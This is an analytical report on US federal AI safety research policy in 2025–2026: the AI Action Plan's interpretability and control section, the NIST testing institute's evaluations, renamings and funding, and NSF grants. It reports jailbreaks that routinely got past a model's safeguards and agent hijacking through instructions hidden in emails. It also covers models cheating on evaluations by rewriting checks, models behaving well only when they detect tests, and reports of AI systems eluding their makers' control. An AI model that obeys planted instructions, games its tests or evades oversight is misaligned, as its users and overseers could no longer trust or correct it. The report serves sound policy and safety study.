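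The effect was therefore greatest on work that had not yet begun. This is hard to measure because there are no cancellation records for projects that nobody proposed.

### Six months without a strategy

The White House released the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, six months after Trump ordered it. Until then, agencies had a goal of AI dominance and a review of their past work, but no list of research priorities to replace Biden's.

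In January, the Council on Foreign Relations outlined three possibilities. The administration might keep Biden's policies but remove the parts it saw as burdens, replace them all, or repeal them without replacement. The outcome varied by policy. OMB replaced its guidance on agencies' use of AI within about ten weeks, while the reporting requirement ended and the testing continued.

Some of Biden's other AI instructions also remained in force. Trump did not revoke Biden's order on AI infrastructure until the day the Action Plan came out, according to Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, an annotated section of the US Code. In January he also left in place a cybersecurity order from Biden's last week in office, which called for research on designing secure AI systems. That spring, federal policy on AI research was spread across old statutes, surviving Biden orders and a review whose results were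 unknown.

Agencies could keep paying for existing projects during the wait. They had little opportunity to start new ones anyway, because Congress funded all of fiscal 2025 through a continuing resolution. The delay mattered more for the next budget, because the White House sent Congress its fiscal 2026 request in the spring of 2025, before the Action Plan was finished. The first full request that could reflect the plan's research priorities was therefore for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

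## What the July 2025 Action Plan asked for

The Action Plan devoted a section to interpretability, control and robustness research, unlike Biden's EO 14110. The section contained one paragraph and three of the plan's more than 90 recommended actions. The plan justified the research mainly on national security grounds and gave agencies no money or deadlines for it.

### The request for comments

In early 2025, OSTP asked the public what the plan should contain. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), Kratsios recalls wondering who would notice a request from an office few people had heard of. About 10,000 responses arrived, from AI companies, financial firms, civil society groups and a few Hollywood stars. Dean Ball, the OSTP adviser who drafted the plan, described the process in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview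 published after he left government. He found a small share of the responses extremely useful, including detailed proposals on electricity for data centers.

Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) devoted their whole submission, *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, to interpretability. The four researchers came from Northeastern University, MIT, the startup Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce. They presented interpretability as a way to achieve the AI dominance that the administration wanted. They argued that drug companies lead in medicine because they understand biochemistry and do not have to guess at new medicines, and that whoever understood AI's internal calculations would likewise lead in AI. As evidence that such understanding was possible, they cited researchers who had extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught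 them to grandmasters.

They complained mainly about access. A researcher can study a model's internal calculations only if the developer allows it, and Meta was the only large American developer releasing its big models openly. Researchers studying "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were therefore using DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, even though OpenAI had built such models first.

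Bau and colleagues proposed a compromise based on the National Deep Inference Fabric, which Bau directs. A researcher sends code to the secure computers where a model runs. The code records or alters the model's internal signals as the model answers a question, and the researcher gets the results, but the weights never leave the developer's control. In their submission, Bau and colleagues asked for sustained funding for interpretability research, including Bau's project; a NIST working group on standards for interpretability and control; and computing power reserved for interpretability at NSF and the Energy and Defense departments.

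The White House adopted only part of this. It recommended a research program but not a working group or reserved computing power. On access, it encouraged companies to release open-weight models, which it considered essential for academic research, but left the decision to them. It also wanted companies to share more models and computing power through the National AI Research Resource pilot, without specifying whether researchers could look inside those models.

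The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, recommends in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* that the government fund interpretability research, arrange joint projects between interpretability experts and federal laboratories, and favor interpretable AI in federal purchases. The Action Plan sets a condition for companies that sell language models to the government, but it concerns ideological bias, and a company could meet it without being able to explain any of its model's outputs.

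It is unclear whether any submission led to the interpretability section. Ball told Statecraft that he had done most of his research for the plan before he joined the White House.

### How the White House wrote it

Trump's order of January 23, 2025 assigned the plan to Kratsios, to the national security adviser, and to David Sacks, the President's special adviser on AI. Ball arrived in mid-April and left on August 11, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He said on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law, that he had a first draft by the end of April or early May (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). Negotiations with agencies took the remaining two and a half months, and he found them much harder than writing the draft.

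Ball controlled the draft and decided what to do when agencies asked for conflicting changes. He sent each agency only the parts that concerned it. If one action under a heading named an agency, he showed that agency every action under the heading, so NSF, for example, presumably saw the whole interpretability section before publication. He also had AI models play agency officials so he could anticipate the officials' objections. Some proposals changed to account for agencies' staff and funding.

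The Action Plan is a set of recommendations. Ball told Statecraft that it contains no "shalls", the word that makes an instruction binding in legal drafting. EO 14110 had directed agencies to act, though it let them wait for appropriations in some cases. Under the Action Plan, an agency that did nothing about interpretability would be ignoring a recommendation, not disobeying an order. Ball relied on persuading agency leaders, whom he visited in person.

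He thought of the headings and their opening paragraphs as the country's AI strategy, and of the actions below them as steps that agencies could take immediately. On this reading, the heading on interpretability gives an agency a reason to start related projects that the plan does not list. For example, an Energy Department laboratory could cite it when proposing a study of how models represent dangerous knowledge.

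### Why the White House wanted this research

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) includes a section called "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". The plan says that experts know in general how large language models work, but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This can make a model's behavior hard to predict, which makes the model hard to use in defense or anywhere else "where lives are at stake". The plan argues that such breakthroughs would therefore let the government make fuller use of AI in national security.

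Suppose a military analyst asks a model to summarize a thousand intercepted messages, and the summary omits the one that mentions an attack. The model may have misread a slang term, or it may have treated all short messages as unimportant. Unless the analyst can find out why, nobody can predict when the error will recur, and a commander would be right not to rely on the next summary.

This is an argument for making AI more usable. Many alignment researchers want the same research because a capable model might pursue goals nobody intended. Both arguments support studying why models do what they do, but they lead to different decisions about a model that already seems reliable. Suppose a model passes every test because it has learned to behave well whenever it detects one. A buyer who cares only about predictability would consider it ready to use, but a researcher worried about misalignment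 would still want to examine its internal workings.

Ball's own reasons covered some of this second concern. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, an August 2025 podcast interview, he said that OpenAI's o3 model could detect that it was talking to someone who had worked on AI policy at the White House. He did not know whether this affected its answers, and he thought the military needed to understand such effects very well. He also suggested that "control" could be called alignment. The section's wording may therefore be narrower than its drafter intended, but the published text that agencies received does not mention models that recognize their users or change their behavior during tests.

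### The three recommended actions

The most substantial action is a "technology development program" to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems and adversarial robustness. DARPA would lead it, in collaboration with the NIST institute and NSF. The three launched it in 2026 as AI Forge. The White House did not specify the program's size, length or how the money would be divided among the three subjects. It also did not define "AI control systems", which could be meant in the broad or the narrow sense.

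The choice of DARPA fits the military justification. DARPA develops technology for defense, so it will probably judge the research partly by whether the military can use the results. That favors tools over theories, though NSF's involvement gives university researchers a way to participate.

The Action Plan next recommends that a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan prioritize "fundamental advancements" in the same three areas. OSTP would lead this plan, which would succeed the 2023 update issued under Biden. The White House wrote "robustness" here without "adversarial", so the strategic plan could also cover failures in unfamiliar conditions. The Action Plan separately recommends that the strategic plan prioritize research into new ways of making AI more capable. Interpretability would therefore be a priority alongside capabilities research, which already attracts far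 more private money.

Like the 2023 update, the new plan would not provide funds, but a program manager could cite it when choosing between two proposals. The White House called the plan "forthcoming" in July 2025 but did not set a publication date.

The last action is a hackathon, a short event at which teams work on technical problems. The Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NIST institute, NSF and academic partners would invite talented people from American universities to test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities". Ball told Frazier and colleagues that every agency wanted a mention in every action, and this one names five federal bodies. It does not assign any of them to organize or fund the event, and it sets no date.

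"Use control" is an unusual term in AI research. In nuclear weapons policy, it means measures that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon while keeping it available to authorized users. If the White House meant something similar here, participants would test whether an outsider could take over a military AI system or make it act without permission. Those tests would not show whether the system itself might evade its operators.

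A hackathon is better suited to testing a model's safeguards than to interpretability research. A team can find a way past the safeguards in a weekend, and the developer can then fix the flaw. Working out how a model represents a concept often takes months and requires access to its weights. The event could reveal specific weaknesses and introduce students to the field, but it would not replace a research program.

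### Evaluations and national security risks

Two other sections ask agencies to test AI systems. The section on evaluations covers AI performance and reliability and includes five actions. NIST would publish guidance to help agencies test the systems they use, and would bring together its consortium of outside organizations to work on better measurement methods. Several science agencies would support research on measurement itself. The Energy Department and NSF would invest in testbeds where researchers could try out AI in realistic settings such as farms and hospitals. The NIST institute would host meetings on evaluation at least twice a year, the only one of the five actions with a schedule.

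Support for "the science of measuring and evaluating AI models" responds to the question of how much testing is enough, which the National Science and Technology Council had raised in 2023. But the White House also wanted testbeds to help researchers bring products to market. A hospital trial measuring how much time an AI system saves would fit the section equally well as one measuring how often the system misleads doctors.

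The section on national security risks is closer to EO 14110. The Action Plan warns that the most powerful models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and recommends that the NIST institute lead tests for these risks in partnership with developers. It also recommends that agencies recruit leading AI researchers and keep their tests up to date. The White House gave a competitive reason for testing American models, arguing that they are the most advanced and their dangers therefore show what foreign adversaries will soon have.

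The institute would also examine adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and "other malicious behavior". Some of this work could draw on alignment research, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular input triggers it, so ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor. The section does not explicitly ask for the same search in American models. Biden's 2024 memorandum had asked the institute to test whether leading models could act maliciously on their own, but the Action Plan's examples of risks mostly involve human misuse.

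Other parts of the plan also address robustness. The section on infrastructure security recommends that AI in safety-critical settings be able to detect "performance shifts" and signs of attack. This is a broader idea of robustness than the DARPA program's, since a worn-out sensor could cause a performance shift without an attack. The plan also asks intelligence agencies to publish a standard on AI assurance, meaning evidence that a system works as it should, and asks the Defense Department to keep refining its guidance on responsible AI.

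### The vocabulary of the two texts

The table shows how often eight terms appear in the plan and how EO 14110 dealt with the same subjects. The counts cover the plan from its introduction to its last page, including headings but not footnotes.

| Term | Uses in the plan | What the plan uses it for | Treatment in EO 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3 | The research section | No research task, only a reference to AI's "opacity and complexity" |
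| Control, controls | 23 | Exports (19 uses) and AI systems (4) | Evasion of human control is part of the definition of a dangerous model |
| Robustness | 3 | The research section | Mainly red-teaming and other tests |
| Alignment | 3 | Chinese propaganda, job training and allies' export policies | No research task |
| Safety | 1 | "Safety-critical" uses of AI | A main aim, starting with "safe" in the title |
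| Risk, risks | 16 | National security tests (6 uses), deepfakes, smuggled chips and other subjects | Mainly weapons, cyberattacks and harm to the public |
| Race | 7 | The AI race (6 uses) and the space race | Not a reason given for the research tasks |
| China, Chinese | 5 | AI models, electricity and international bodies | Not a reason given for the research tasks |

The clearest change from Biden's executive order is in the language of safety. The order refers to safety in its title, while the Trump White House's 23-page plan uses the word once. The plan applies "alignment" to AI models only once, when discussing whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions.

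These counts can mislead. "Control" is the most frequent term in the table only because the plan discusses chip exports at length. The plan's warning that models' "inner workings" are poorly understood is about interpretability but does not use the word. One sentence that creates a research program matters more than ten mentions in an introduction, and neither shows how much agencies spent.

The plan's section on national security risks calls for many of the same tests as Biden's order, so the near absence of the word "safety" does not prove that the White House had lost interest in dangerous models. Political considerations may have influenced the wording. In a June 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball said he had left AI governance mostly out of the plan, partly because the administration had not been very open to the subject. He also said he had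 written for officials who would later take advanced AI more seriously and reread the text differently.

### Money and later budget guidance

The plan had no budget and contains no dollar figures. Ball told Statecraft that he had chosen actions agencies could take with their existing legal powers and funds, and he told Frazier and colleagues that the plan did not explicitly call for moving money within agencies' budgets. This made the plan easier for agencies to accept, but it also meant that a new interpretability program would have to compete for funds with projects they already supported, at least until a later budget.

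The next opportunity to influence budgets came two months later. McKenzie (2025), in *AI and Quantum Among Top White House R&D Priorities for FY2027*, reported that Kratsios and OMB's director, Russell Vought, had issued guidance on research priorities for fiscal 2027. Agencies use such guidance to decide which kinds of research to favor in the proposals they send to OMB, before the President's request goes to Congress. The guidance does not request a specific amount or provide any money.

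The guidance repeated the Action Plan's priority and expanded it. For AI, the White House (2025) listed four areas of emphasis:

- new AI architectures;
- techniques that need less data or perform better;
- the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems";
- adversarial robustness, resilience and security.

Two of the four therefore correspond to the interpretability section. The memo also names better methods for evaluating AI as a priority. "Steerability" was new, and the guidance does not define it, but the national security memorandum of June 2026 later used it in a sense close to alignment. The fiscal 2027 guidance left out the military justification, so an agency such as NSF could propose interpretability research for its scientific value alone.

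The priority was still one of many in the memo. AI was one of six technologies under the first of five headings, which also covered quantum computing, semiconductors and advanced manufacturing. The rest of the memo included missile defense, polar research and a return to the moon. An agency could therefore follow the memo closely without spending anything on interpretability.

A year later, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), the guidance for fiscal 2028, had a different emphasis. It made the Genesis Mission a central research priority. This program aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Under the guidance, agencies should fund AI models for particular sciences, the datasets to train them, and laboratories where AI systems design and run experiments. In each case AI is mainly a tool for studying something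 else, such as fusion or new materials, rather than the object of study.

Kratsios and Vought wanted to avoid "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". This may or may not count against interpretability research. The largest AI companies have interpretability teams, so an official could argue that it does not need federal money. But the companies choose which of their own models outsiders can examine, and they have less reason to pay for methods that would mainly help a competitor or a government inspector. In the same memo, Kratsios and Vought told agencies to prioritize work that industry is unlikely to do, and independent interpretability research is a reasonable candidate.

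### Praise and criticism

Ball had expected critics to attack the plan for both too much and too little emphasis on risks. Its reception was better than he had predicted, and he thought this helped in practice. In his last weeks at the White House, more officials asked for OSTP's advice and seemed eager to carry out the plan. Agencies did not have to follow it, so its popularity was one of the few sources of pressure on them.

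The interpretability section impressed some people who worry about AI risks. ARI, an advocacy group that supports safeguards on AI, described the "call for major investment" in this research as central to the plan. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and did not vote for Trump, called the plan "broadly accelerationist" but praised it as sophisticated, citing its support for interpretability and evaluations. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, especially welcomed the tests for national security risks but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it.

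Five days after the White House published the plan, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, criticized it in an article titled *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The article listed "interpretability and model behavior" among the high-stakes gaps that the plan overlooked, and argued that risks in these areas might require a more active federal role.

ARI's praise and AEI's criticism are hard to reconcile, and neither quite fits the text. Interpretability appears in a section heading and two of the three actions below it, so the White House did not overlook it. But the section committed no money, so "major investment" is too generous. AEI's criticism is stronger as a complaint about the scale of the federal response.

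Ball has criticized the plan too. In June 2026, as he prepared to join OpenAI, he told The Cognitive Revolution that it read like three dozen separate objectives and lacked a unifying vision. He wished he had explained more clearly that AI systems would soon be able to act on their own across many kinds of work. He also wished he had advised officials on how to respond without panicking when AI became frightening. He estimated that agencies had completed 30 to 40 percent of the plan, including classified work, and cited the military's adoption of AI as one success.

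## The testing institute at NIST

The Action Plan relied on the NIST institute for much of its testing agenda. The institute was less than two years old when the plan came out, and Congress had set aside no more than $10 million a year for it. It has kept testing leading models under two presidents and three names, mostly for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It has done less work on whether models pursue what people intend.

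### The AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed EO 14110. Its job was to test advanced models and write guidance for their developers. NIST does not regulate AI companies, so the institute could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. According to FedScoop, it also worked with a consortium of more than 200 companies and other organizations on tasks from Biden's order, such as guidance on red-teaming.

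The institute's first appropriation had support from both parties. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* names two Democrats and two Republicans who had asked for it. Congress provided "up to $10 million" for fiscal 2024, which Senate Democrats called a down payment, but it also cut NIST's total budget by nearly 12 percent that year. Because the $10 million was a ceiling, the institute had to compete for it with laboratories that were losing funding.

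More money came in July 2024, when the Technology Modernization Fund gave the Commerce Department $10 million to help the institute grow, according to GSA (2024), which houses the fund. The fund normally pays for upgrades to agencies' computer systems. The one-time award could have doubled the institute's resources. Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, welcomed it but told FedScoop that AI safety needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations".

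The Biden administration asked Congress for more money for fiscal 2025. More than 80 organizations, companies and universities signed a letter supporting NIST's funding request for AI work, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). Congress funded that whole year through a continuing resolution, so the request did not lead to a larger institute.

The institute had more success with companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test major models before and after release. It planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Either company could withdraw, but the agreements let officials run their own tests, which Biden's reporting requirement did not.

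### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The US and British institutes first tested a model together in autumn 2024. It was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they gave the company their findings before the model's release on October 22. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards worked.

In many of the tests, the model acted as an agent, meaning that it used software tools to work through a task in steps. At each step, the testers' software sent the model the task, a list of tools and a record of what it had done so far. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed a command. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and added the result to the record. This continued until the model finished or ran out of steps (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

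A model can fail such a test because of a confusing prompt or a missing program, in which case the result understates its abilities. Staff therefore tried the tests on a separate set of practice tasks, read the results and fixed any problems before the full evaluation.

The testers compared the new model with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives these results:

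| Test | Tester | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving other AI models (100% is the best human improvement) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. In the first row, the new model solved 13 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. The institutes measured uncertainty with the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For 13 successes in 40 tasks, it is:

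√(0.325 × 0.675) ÷ √40 ≈ 0.074, or about 7 percentage points

The gap between the two models was only 2.5 points, so a different selection of challenges could easily have reversed their order.

The US institute tested the model on biology with multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without tools, the model did much worse than human experts in most categories. With access to software for analyzing biological data, it did better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, an ability that a test of the model alone would have missed.

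The US institute tested the safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and in most cases the model answered requests it should have refused. The British institute also used its own jailbreaks and found that it could routinely get past the safeguards. Both noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other AI systems.

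The institutes warned that their results did not show whether the model was safe to release. They had limited time to test it, and later users would probably find better ways to use the model and to defeat its safeguards. They also spent much less on running the model than a person would be paid for the same work, so their results may understate what it could do with a larger budget.

Only the safeguards test, one of the four, fell within the three research areas that the Action Plan later named, because it tested robustness. The others measured abilities. They could show that a model was good at hacking, but not whether it would hack a system without being asked. A second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, covered the same subjects except safeguards.

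### The first renaming and "demonstrable risks"

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent consortium members a revised research agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" and made reducing ideological bias a priority. The revisions affected what outside partners would work on but did not by themselves stop the institute's tests.

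In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025), a presentation to NIST's advisers, the center would stay within NIST and be industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. Brad Carson, president of ARI, the advocacy group that later praised the Action Plan, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

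Carson was largely right about the tests, but the new mandate narrowed the institute's focus to "demonstrable risks", giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The institute's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still uses this wording.

The examples are all risks that an evaluator can demonstrate. To demonstrate a cyber risk, for instance, the evaluator can have a model break into a test computer. It is harder to demonstrate that a model would resist its developer's control, because it might do so only in untested situations or when it detects no sign of a test. A manager could therefore read "demonstrable" as a reason to leave that risk to others.

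The phrase does not rule that work out, however, and events may have made it easier to justify, because by September 2026 loss of control was at least partly a demonstrated risk. That month, Trump asked AI companies to police themselves. His request followed what *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, called alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control.

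The institute also had to compare American AI with foreign rivals, track the adoption of foreign models, and check those models for security flaws, foreign influence, and hidden malicious behavior. Its mandate included opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring American dominance of international standards. Apart from the search for hidden malicious behavior, these tasks have little to do with alignment research.

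### Hijacked agents and cheating models

The institute began publishing comparisons with Chinese models in 2025, starting with several from DeepSeek. The most detailed recent one, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), shows how much robustness research such a comparison can contain.

One part of the assessment dealt with agent hijacking. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to summarize the day's email, and one message contains hidden instructions to forward the user's files to a stranger. If the agent follows those instructions, it has been hijacked. This is both a robustness failure and an alignment problem, because the agent is no longer doing what its user intended.

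To measure hijacking, the institute built a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. Testers hid attacks in all three places and used four malicious tasks, which gave 12 combinations. For each combination, they used one set of scenarios to find the most effective of 31 public attacks, then measured its success on another set. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

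A developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already public, so the institute also used an automated system to search for new ones tailored to each model. This test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models in the test, but fewer than the American models with private weights.

The results on safeguards were mixed as well. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. But it refused none of the ten tasks that required it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, which security researchers also do. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. A determined user could get at least this much from the model, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

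The institute has also published a research post called "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations". An agent that has to repair a program until it passes a set of checks might cheat by rewriting the checks. This is a form of specification gaming, which the National Science and Technology Council named as a long-term risk in 2023. Cheating is also a practical problem for the institute, because it makes a model seem more capable than it is.

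A model can also get an inflated score without cheating in this way if its training data included the test questions and answers, so the institute keeps some tests private. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, on coding. On a widely used public test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 87 percent. On the institute's private test, which requires a model to rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. The institute found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on this test than even the older Opus 4.6.

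The institute compares models across many tests using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty together. On the institute's scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead should solve it about 91 percent of the time. The method also lets the institute estimate a score for a model that has taken only part of a test.

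Much of the institute's other work in early 2026 was on how to run evaluations. It published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to automated tests, and asked for comments by March 31. In a second document, it argued that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their conclusions, and in a third it discussed monitoring AI systems after deployment. The institute also agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate models that federal agencies might buy, and it joined DARPA and NSF in AI Forge.

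This work addresses the question, raised in 2023, of how much testing is enough. It has little to do with interpretability, because an evaluator can follow every recommendation about sampling and uncertainty and report a model's score accurately without learning why the model behaved as it did.

### Funding in fiscal 2026 and 2027

The Trump administration gave the institute more to do in 2025 while proposing to cut the budget of its parent agency, NIST. The administration's fiscal 2026 request would have cut $325 million, according to MeriTalk. Of that, $125 million was to come from scientific and technical research, including work on cybersecurity and privacy. The administration justified the cut by saying that NIST had funded curricula promoting "a radical climate agenda".

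The Republican-led House subcommittee responsible for NIST's budget rejected the cut early on and proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, to $1.28 billion. The final act gave NIST $1.85 billion. It passed with support from both parties, by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to Federal Budget IQ.

The institute gained much less than NIST did. Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, of which up to $10 million could go to the institute. That ceiling was the same as in fiscal 2024, though the institute had since taken on work involving foreign models, agent security and the tasks in the Action Plan. The full $10 million would be about half a percent of NIST's appropriation.

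In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organizations and universities asked House appropriators for more money in fiscal 2027 to fund NIST's work on interpretability, as well as testing and security. They did not propose a figure for the institute in their letter. In November, a month into the new fiscal year, the Associated Press still put the institute's allocation at $10 million a year and compared it unfavorably with the budget of its British counterpart. There was no sign of an increase by then.

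### Changes of leadership and the halt in public reports

The institute had three leaders in 2026. A new director started in April and lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and since then NIST's director has also been the institute's acting director. The Associated Press described the institute as "tiny" and reported that other staff had left too. Such turnover is a particular problem for an organization that relies on voluntary agreements, because companies have to trust the people to whom they give unreleased models.

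In his order of June 2, 2026, which set up the voluntary testing framework, Trump also told the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The National Security Agency's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. This work resembled the institute's, and some officials considered it duplication.

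A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The officials were reportedly worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The Journal expected the institute to keep testing models internally.

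The government has a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker do the same. But a summary of the scores carries less risk, and outside researchers need to know the government's testing methods to find mistakes in them.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let the institute publish again. He argued in his letter that public findings help American developers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the National Security Agency's role and wanted the agency to work with the institute. OpenAI also called for a stronger institute.

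The halt was less complete than some reports suggested. NIST (2026) released the assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, more than five weeks after the Journal's story. The assessment included scores for an early version of Mythos, which did much better than GLM-5.2 at developing cyberattacks. The institute had tested the abilities of the leading American models using versions with some safeguards switched off. The public could not get these versions, so the institute evidently still had special access. By then, Google, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to provide models with few or no safeguards.

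These American scores appeared only as comparisons in a report about a Chinese model. The institute published a full account of its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but the public had much less information about its tests of American models in 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished its new testing framework in August and still had not released it in September.

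The institute resumed some publishing in the autumn, with general guidance. One document covers how developers should prepare for and respond to incidents during training and evaluation. Outside customers usually aren't using a model at that stage, so an incident may well come from the model's own behavior, such as reaching computers outside its test environment. Guidance on such incidents is closer to control in the narrow sense than most of the institute's work. NIST's cybersecurity program had identified a need for it at a workshop in May that drew more than 400 people. NIST's report on the workshop, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers unintended actions by AI systems as well as misuse and attacks.

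On November 24, the institute released a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability at a task, such as making a weapon. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asks for public comments on the draft, which are due in February 2027. Like the guidance on incidents, the draft covers methods and does not assess a particular company's model.

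### A third name and a move toward the White House

By October 2026, the institute was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, and the institute's page now uses "SI" where it once used "AI". The new name therefore does not mean that the institute has started to study systems more intelligent than people.

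A change in the institute's supervision is more important. On October 12, The Information reported that three of the institute's senior officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director who had led work on the Action Plan. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the institute, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two former officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report to the White House informally, so the institute formally remained part of Commerce.

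A White House official said the move would solve coordination problems with Commerce and bring the institute's leaders closer to decisions on AI. According to the Associated Press, others argue that it could also make the institute more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. These arguments have some merit. If the institute found a serious danger in a model days before its release, direct access to Kratsios could matter more than a careful report published months later.

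Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make such policy. The institute was never fully independent, because one commerce secretary created it and another renamed it. But NIST has a long reputation for impartial measurement, and its laboratories are some distance from the President's political staff.

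The critics have the stronger evidence so far. The three officials would now answer to Cairncross, who had reportedly helped stop the institute's public reports in June. The supporters' case depends on benefits that had not appeared by November, when the institute still had a $10 million allocation and no permanent director.

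## University grants from the National Science Foundation

NSF invests more than $700 million a year in AI, according to its web page *Super Intelligence*. That is about 70 times the ceiling Congress set for the NIST institute. Only a small part of this money has gone to alignment research. The clearest examples are a grant program on safe AI systems and a shared facility for studying the internal workings of large models. NSF started both under President Biden, but neither originated in EO 14110.

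### How NSF chooses projects

NSF usually invites proposals by publishing a solicitation, which describes the research it wants, the money available and the deadline. A program officer typically sends each proposal to three to ten outside experts, who judge whether the project would advance knowledge and whether it would benefit society. The experts advise the program officer, who decides which projects to recommend for funding. A more senior official approves the choice, and a grants officer signs the award. NSF tries to answer applicants within six months.

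Many awards are standard grants, for which NSF commits the whole amount at the start. NSF pays for other projects in installments. If it signs a four-year standard grant in a president's third year, the research can continue well into the next presidency without further action by Congress.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program on February 27, 2023, eight months before Biden signed EO 14110. A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine learning component, from a self-driving car to a chatbot. The solicitation, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), lays out a plan to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 standard grants. Smaller projects could get up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

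Open Philanthropy, a private funder of work on the risks of advanced AI, gave NSF $5 million for the program, a quarter of the planned total. Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, could observe the review process and read the experts' unsigned comments, but NSF chose the winners. Employees of the two organizations could not take part in any proposal.

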